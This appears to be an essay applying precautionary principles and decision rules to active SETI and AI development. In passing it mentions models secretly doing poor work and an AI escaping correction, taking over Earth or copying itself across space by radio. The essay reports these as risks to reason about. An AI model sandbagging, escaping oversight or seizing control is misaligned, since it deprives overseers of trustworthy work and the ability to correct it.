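Assigning the burden of proof determines who has to make a case, but people still need a way to choose when nobody trusts the probabilities in that case. Decision theorists use the term "risk" when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette, "uncertainty" when people know only the outcomes, and "ignorance" when people cannot even list the outcomes. Active SETI and AI involve both uncertainty and ignorance. They also involve "deep uncertainty", where the parties cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links them.

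The best-known response is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protecting against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm.

### What harm, what evidence, what remedy

Precautionary principles differ a great deal. The 1992 Rio Declaration covers only serious or irreversible damage, and it only rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A 1998 statement from a conference at Wingspread, in the United States, covers any threat to health or the environment and calls for precautions even if the causes are not fully established.

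The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. A damage condition specifies which harms count, a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence must link the activity to the harm, and a remedy specifies what to do. The table varies these parts and applies each resulting version to the disputes over AI risk and active SETI. The verdicts are judgements made for comparison.

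| Harm that counts | Evidence required | Remedy | Powerful message to a nearby star | Next leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | Bare possibility | Ban | Banned | Banned |
| Existential catastrophe | Some evidence for every step | Ban | Allowed, since nobody has evidence of an ETI there | Disputed, since there is evidence for some steps |
| Existential catastrophe | Bare possibility | Publish the details and run any useful tests | Allowed after publication | Allowed after testing |
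| Any serious harm | Good evidence | Measures worth their cost | Allowed | Allowed with limits, for example on help with cyberattacks |

If the precautionary principle is changed to require more evidence, it no longer bans messages, and if it is changed to prescribe a milder remedy, both bans are lifted. Two people can therefore both endorse "the precautionary principle" and disagree about every actual case.

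Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread statement leaves all three of its parts vague, including the remedy. A precaution can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage while the activity continues, or arranging in advance to repair it. AI developers can take all four kinds of precaution: they can decide not to build a system, train it better, restrict what it can reach, or keep backups of whatever it might destroy. A sender can abstain, or choose a weaker signal or a different star, but can do almost nothing to limit or repair the damage once the signal has left.

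They also point out that if the precautionary principle applies only when there is strong evidence of a threat, it no longer helps in the uncertain cases people wanted it for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Alan Randall would require less evidence of a threat when the remedy is itself likely to produce more evidence. This favours testing AI models early, since the tests both protect people and teach them about the models. Not sending messages to aliens also protects people, if there is a danger, but teaches them nothing about aliens.

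### When every option is forbidden

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, not to mild ones like Rio's. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes strong versions as reversing the burden of proof and not being limited to serious or irreversible damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong version "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option.

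Manson made a similar objection to the rule in the table's first row, under which the bare possibility of a catastrophe justifies a ban. He compared the rule to Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. But it is also possible that God punishes people who believe out of caution. If bare possibilities count, they also count against a ban, because an ETI might destroy civilisations that keep quiet, or a world without advanced AI might die in a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

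Defenders of precaution reply that governments have usually taken too little of it. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution. He found that many of them had led to no regulation, and that most of the rules that did exist were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in regulating real hazards such as asbestos did far more damage. This is a fair reply to people who think governments are too timid, although such a review would have trouble finding medicines that were never invented because of caution. It doesn't answer Sunstein's logical point, which calls for a better rule.

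### Two repairs

The simplest precautionary rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes, but it can be absurdly timid. Someone choosing between a plan that yields 7 or 6 and a plan that yields 15 or 5 would have to take the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore accepts the rule only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

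1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Active SETI meets the first condition, and the third if contact could end in extinction. It may also meet the second, since most people could probably do without the knowledge aliens might send, though Vakoch would disagree. The main difficulty is the fourth, the demand for plausibility, which the philosopher Jeroen Hopster discusses and Henry Shue called an "anti-paranoia requirement". An attack from another star breaks no known law of physics, but nobody has evidence of an attacker, and the two sides dispute whether that makes the attack realistic.

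AI does better on the fourth condition, because the systems exist and researchers have watched models secretly do poor work. It does worse on the second, because someone with a fatal illness cares a great deal about what advanced AI might add to her life and so has no reason to settle for the guaranteed minimum.

Critics doubt that any single rule captures sensible caution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a collection of practices from navigation fits our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) in effect questions Gardiner's first condition. It argues that the better reason for precaution is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight, even when people know the probabilities. If so, better estimates of the danger would not remove the case for caution.

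Steel repairs the precautionary principle by adjusting the harm, the evidence required and the remedy to fit one another. He requires consistency, which means that a version of the principle must not rule out the precaution it recommends. He also requires efficiency, which means that people should choose the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test. In practice, they first set a safety target, then look for the lowest standard of evidence they can apply consistently.

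Suppose the aim of a policy on messages to extraterrestrials is that no human decision should lead to extinction. If the mere possibility of extinction is enough to rule out a policy, a ban on messages fails, because silence might prevent a rescue. If we require a description of how the extinction would happen, the ban does slightly better, because a rescue needs everything an attack needs (a listener, a response and a way to reach us) as well as another disaster to rescue us from. A general ban is still inefficient, because restricting only the few strong transmitters would remove nearly all of the added risk at a much lower cost.

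With AI, the danger of stopping is much easier to describe. For example, a less careful developer might take the lead. If a plausible story of catastrophe is enough to forbid building AI, then this plausible story about stopping has to count too. That is a reason to prefer a halt that also binds rivals, or tests that are less burdensome than a halt.

### Three policies for messages

Adam Korbitz made a criticism like Sunstein's in the debate over active SETI in 2014. He argued that precaution makes people focus on selfish, dangerous aliens and overlook risks that are at least as likely, such as losing the benefits of contact with kind ones. He added that unfounded talk of danger could turn the public against SETI and science in general.

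Korbitz is right that lost benefits belong in the calculation, but nobody has shown that kind aliens are as likely as dangerous ones. Transmitting by mistake is also irreversible because the signal cannot be called back, whereas people who wrongly keep silent can still transmit in 2100.

The three policies in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* are ways to decide without knowing whether contact would be good. Each fills in the unknown average effect of contact in the value equation.

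| Policy | Assumed effect of contact | Value of sending | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | Harmful | Negative | Send nothing, at least until a search succeeds |
| Assumed benevolence | Beneficial | Positive if the expected benefit exceeds the cost | Send when good targets are cheap enough to reach |
| Preliminary neutrality | Zero | Minus the cost | No case for public money, but anyone may send at their own expense |

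Assumed benevolence does not require sending now, since telescopes will soon provide a better list of target planets. Under preliminary neutrality, everyone would stop sending once anyone detected an ETI, so that the world could discuss it. The paper also considers a stricter version of the malevolence assumption, under which humanity waits until it has matured morally. The paper also raises the question of why anyone who held that view would search, if no reply could follow for hundreds or thousands of years.

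Neutrality rests on the very specific claim that the possible harms and benefits of sending a message cancel out to an average effect of exactly zero. Not knowing whether the average is positive or negative is no reason to set it to zero. The policy is easier to defend as a political compromise between people who want to send messages and people who don't want to pay for them.

Precautionary malevolence has the opposite problem. It requires people to assume that contact would be harmful, although its supporters could reach the same conclusion without this assumption. A person who follows maximin refuses to send messages because aliens might be hostile, even if she thinks they are probably friendly. Hawking's critics often attack his picture of aliens as plunderers, but their criticism would not affect her reasoning.

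### One decision under three rules

A table of invented numbers shows that the choice of decision rule can matter as much as the facts. A developer can launch a powerful AI system now, test it first, or never launch it. If the system is safe, launching it now is worth 100, and launching it after the delay for testing is worth 80. Launching a dangerous system is worth −1,000. The tests catch 19 in 20 dangerous systems, and the developer abandons the launch of any system they catch, so testing a dangerous system is worth −50 on average.

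Regret is the gap between an option's outcome and the best outcome available in the same situation. Under minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Option | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous | Largest regret | Expected value at 1% danger | Expected value at 10% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 89 | −10 |
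| Test first | 80 | −50 | 50 | 78.7 | 67 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At a 1 per cent chance of danger, expected value favours launching now, minimax regret favours testing, and maximin favours never launching. Expected value is the only rule whose answer depends on the probability. It favours launching now below about 2 per cent, testing from there up to about 62 per cent, and never launching above that. Under this rule, the developer would launch at once if the chance of danger were 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median for extinction, but would test if it were the experts' 3 per cent.

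Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account without needing a probability, which makes it an appealing compromise here, but its answer depends on how the table divides the situation into cases. If we split the "dangerous" column into one case where the tests work and one where they fail, testing has a possible regret of 1,000, and never launching becomes the minimax-regret choice, even though the expected values stay the same. Anyone who recommends the rule therefore has to defend the choice of columns.

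Active SETI is much like this table without the middle row, since no test can reveal what an ETI would do. With the same invented values, maximin and minimax regret both favour silence. Only someone who trusts an estimate that puts the probability of harm below about 9 per cent has a reason to send.

The two cautious rules, maximin and minimax regret, can recommend different actions. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 if people treat the lake, because it might die anyway, and −12 if they don't, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours treatment, because treating the lake in vain is 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing when treatment would have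 worked is 7 worse than treating it. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people give up.

All these calculations leave out surprises. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin that favours the better understood of two options. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the harm from the option more open to surprises. New technology has brought many pleasant surprises too, so that condition cannot be taken for granted. It seems safer to assume that most surprises will be unpleasant when a system might escape correction, because people could not stop the unpleasant ones.

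### What it costs to delay AI

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the two mistakes governments could make over a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to human extinction. Governments that wrongly sign give up medical, scientific and economic benefits, and countries outside the treaty may overtake them.

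In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest recent case that these lost benefits are enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. When *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if

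(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If people valued each future year 3 per cent less than the year before, the death rates Bostrom uses would give a limit of about 44 per cent, even with the full gain. He considers only people alive now and does not claim that such a risk is acceptable all things considered. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors would affect the best timing.

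The comparison with "never" also matters less than it seems, because most proposals are for a delay. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is usually to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can study the real system. The length of the pause should depend on test results. The case for launching early is stronger when safety progress is very slow, because waiting gains little, and when it is very fast, because a short wait is enough.

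The disagreement about delay is about how much it would reduce the risk that everyone dies, as a rough calculation shows. About 170,000 people die each day, so if AI could have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, or 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.8 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut that risk from 10 per cent to 8 should therefore wait, but a cut from 1 per cent to 0.9 would be too small to justify the delay.

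In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's models ignore future generations, whom many people care about. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

The first objection changes the answer most. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future people count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile to make extinction less likely. The dispute over AI is therefore partly about whose lives count, and better estimates of the danger cannot settle that.

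Active SETI has no similarly strong argument for acting soon. Delaying a message postpones a conversation that would take decades and will probably never happen, and nobody can point to a patient who will die because of the delay.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people are uncertain and may learn more later, a reversible choice has extra value, called quasi-option value, because it keeps their options open. For example, people can wait a year before deciding whether to log an ancient forest, but they cannot restore it once they have cut it down.

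Suppose an irreversible step has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 20 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. Its expected value is 18 − 10, or 8. Waiting ten years would reduce the possible gain to 15. If people learn during those years whether the step is dangerous, they take it only when it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 15, or 13.5. If they learn nothing and take the step anyway, waiting is worth only 3.5. With these numbers, waiting is better if it would expose more than 45 per cent of the dangerous cases.

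Delaying active SETI will do little harm, but people will learn little about alien intentions while they wait. In AI, people learn quickly because they can test each model, but millions may die because of a delay. Both the benefit and the harm of waiting are therefore easier to demonstrate for AI.

The argument also assumes that waiting is reversible, which some people deny. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to scare off the investors who fund most current progress, which would make restarting hard and might mean humanity never builds superintelligence. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the risk of an extremely long stop is low, and compares the worry to that of a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again.

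Grace seems to be right that a pause in AI development is unlikely to become permanent. Investors might well be unwilling to fund AI for a decade, but the chips, the published research and the wish for cures would still exist. wolajacy's argument is better as a reason to expect a pause to last longer than planned, which would increase its drawbacks.

A pause can also include conditions for ending it. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one company stops trying to make its models more capable and moves the staff to safety research and products. If other companies do not follow, the company starts training again. Irving concedes that the evidence about whether others are following would be ambiguous, and that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence.

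Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so the project wants an early pause followed by an international deal. They disagree largely about how fast safety research can go, which determined the value of a year's delay above.

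### Protection that does not depend on the forecast

If people cannot agree on a probability, they can look for measures that help across most of the range of estimates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) recommend a broad set of defences, of which giving AI the right aims is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Building resilience could include repairing software faster after AI finds flaws in it, or detecting new diseases earlier.

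Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on keeping the technology in a few hands. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat the status quo as the goal. Their example is the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

Chisholm and Clarke recommended "dual purpose" policies for climate change, which do some good even if the main danger never appears. Early detection of disease is such a policy, because it would save lives even if every fear about AI were wrong. In the decision table, such a policy would improve the outcomes in both columns, so people who follow different decision rules could all support it.

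Resilience helps most when a disaster leaves people able to recover. It would limit the damage from an AI system that shut down hospitals, and it might keep a small seizure of power from growing, but it would help much less against a system that could defeat all human resistance. People who think such a system is likely will therefore see resilience as a supplement to a pause. Active SETI has few comparable measures, because hardly any protection against an interstellar attack would have another use.

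### Pascal's mugging

Expected value reasoning has a well-known problem with tiny probabilities of vast outcomes. In a dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal gives the promise one chance in a trillion, an offer of a thousand trillion dollars has an expected value of 1,000 dollars, which is more than the wallet contains. The mugger can always name a larger sum, so a person who strictly follows expected value would hand over her money to anyone who promised a large enough reward.

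Arguments about extinction can take the same form. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction is 1 in 100 million, so the claim holds only if the future contains at least 10¹⁶ lives. With that many lives at stake, almost any precaution looks worthwhile.

The main dispute about AI does not depend on such numbers. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans at about 50 per cent. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 260, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. Any of these estimates may be wrong, but a person can take them seriously while counting only people alive today. The mugging problem arises only when somebody defends a particular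 project by multiplying its tiny effect on the risk by trillions of future lives.

The argument against sending a single message does have the form of a mugging. Suppose the chance that a civilisation lives at the target star is 1 in 30 million, as on Drake's later estimate, and that a message that reached one would have a 1 in 100 chance of leading to human extinction. The total risk would be 1 in 3 billion, and the expected loss among the eight billion people now alive would be about three lives. Counting 10¹⁶ future people raises the expected loss to more than three million lives, so whether the message looks reckless depends almost entirely on people who do not exist yet. The argument for sending it can take the same form, if somebody claims a tiny chance that contact would save all those future lives.

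A transmitter that ran for decades and reached 1,000 stars would bring the risk to about 1 in 3 million. By the figure Caballero used, that is roughly the chance of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hitting Earth within the next thirty years. Astronomers already track asteroids, so it is reasonable to consider a risk of that size. The numbers are guesses, but opponents of active SETI have a much better case against a large programme than against one faint greeting.

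Some philosophers would avoid Pascal's mugging by ignoring probabilities below some cut-off. But senders could then divide a large programme into single messages, each with a probability of harm below the cut-off, so the cut-off would have to apply to the programme as a whole. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, takes the opposite approach and openly borrows from Pascal. He argues that self-interest can justify precaution even for people who do not believe the models that predict catastrophe. His argument is more persuasive when the models have some support, because otherwise it faces Manson's many-gods objection.

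### Asking aliens for help against AI

A few people who expect AI to kill everyone soon have proposed using active SETI to call for help. They reason that kind aliens might arrive in time and that hostile ones could not make things much worse. This eccentric proposal is a useful test of precaution because it would risk one unprecedented catastrophe to try to avoid another.

Let *d* be the chance that AI will destroy humanity, *r* the chance that a message brings a rescue if we need one, and *a* the chance that it brings a fatal attack. A rescue matters only if AI would have killed us, and an attack changes the outcome only if it would not have. Sending therefore improves the chance of survival if

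*d* × *r* > (1 − *d*) × *a*

| Chance that AI destroys humanity | A message improves the odds if a rescue is |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 9 times as likely as an attack |
| 50% | more likely than an attack |
| 99% | more than 1/99 as likely as an attack |

A person who is almost sure of doom from AI should therefore send a message to aliens that she would consider reckless if she thought AI was safe, even if her opinion of aliens is the same in both cases. One critic of the proposal replied that anyone less than 99 per cent sure of doom should refuse to send it. That is true only if aliens are much more likely to attack us than to rescue us, and nobody knows how the two likelihoods compare.

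Distance is the stronger objection. A radio reply from Luyten's Star would take about 25 years, and a ship would take much longer, while some forecasters expect AI that outperforms top experts before 2028. An ETI close enough to help in time would probably be watching us already. So both *r* and *a* are close to zero over the period that matters, and sending a message makes little difference either way.

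In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, Miller and Turchin (2025) suggest a subtler message that does not depend on a rescue. It would warn aliens that Earth may soon produce a misaligned superintelligence, and tell them not to run any program or build any device described in later messages from Earth. Miller and Turchin expect such an AI to spread through space fastest by sending copies of itself as radio signals. Since all radio travels at the speed of light, a warning sent first would arrive first, provided that the aliens could detect it.

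They claim the warning has several benefits for humans. If aliens are already watching, it might lead them to treat us better. An AI that expected aliens to be wary of it would have less to gain from taking over the Earth, so it might be slightly less inclined to try. The message could also ask aliens to treat any AI according to how it had treated its makers, which would give an AI a reason to keep people alive.

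Miller and Turchin admit that the campaign could make AI safety look ridiculous and that, if people succeed in building safe AI, aliens may distrust everything it sends them. They dismiss the fear of revealing our position, because any society able to harm us has probably noticed the signs of life in our atmosphere. They add that by the time it could respond to a message, we will almost certainly have a superintelligence of our own.

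This reply does not account for the content of the warning. Aliens who have tolerated a planet with life on it might feel differently if its inhabitants announce that it may soon attack them. Miller and Turchin acknowledge that it is unclear whether watching aliens would stop us peacefully or by "total annihilation", so the message could provoke the response it was meant to soften.

The proposal also has a problem of range. The suggested target is the Andromeda galaxy, partly because distant aliens would have longer to prepare. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, more than twelve times the range that Haqq-Misra and colleagues gave for a bare tone from Arecibo, so a listener there would need more than 150 times the antenna area assumed in that estimate. A readable warning would be much harder to receive than a tone. And the warning would deter an AI only if the AI thought somebody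 was there to hear it, which it would have no better reason to believe than we do.

The case for caution about listening to alien signals can also reverse. Much as Turchin and Denkenberger recommended, Miller and Turchin would normally avoid such signals. But they argue that if people were about to build a hostile AI anyway, a message from a civilisation that had made its own AI safe might be the only way to survive. This argument again depends on near-certainty that AI would otherwise kill everyone. If the risk were 10 per cent, following instructions from an unknown sender would endanger the 90 per cent of futures in which people would have survived without them.

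Neither proposal seems worth carrying out, because a message would do so little in the time available. But they show a weakness in any precautionary rule that covers only one hazard. A rule about aliens would forbid the warning, while a rule about AI could require it. To choose between the rules, people have to compare how much each option changes the total risk, using the uncertain probabilities they had hoped to avoid.
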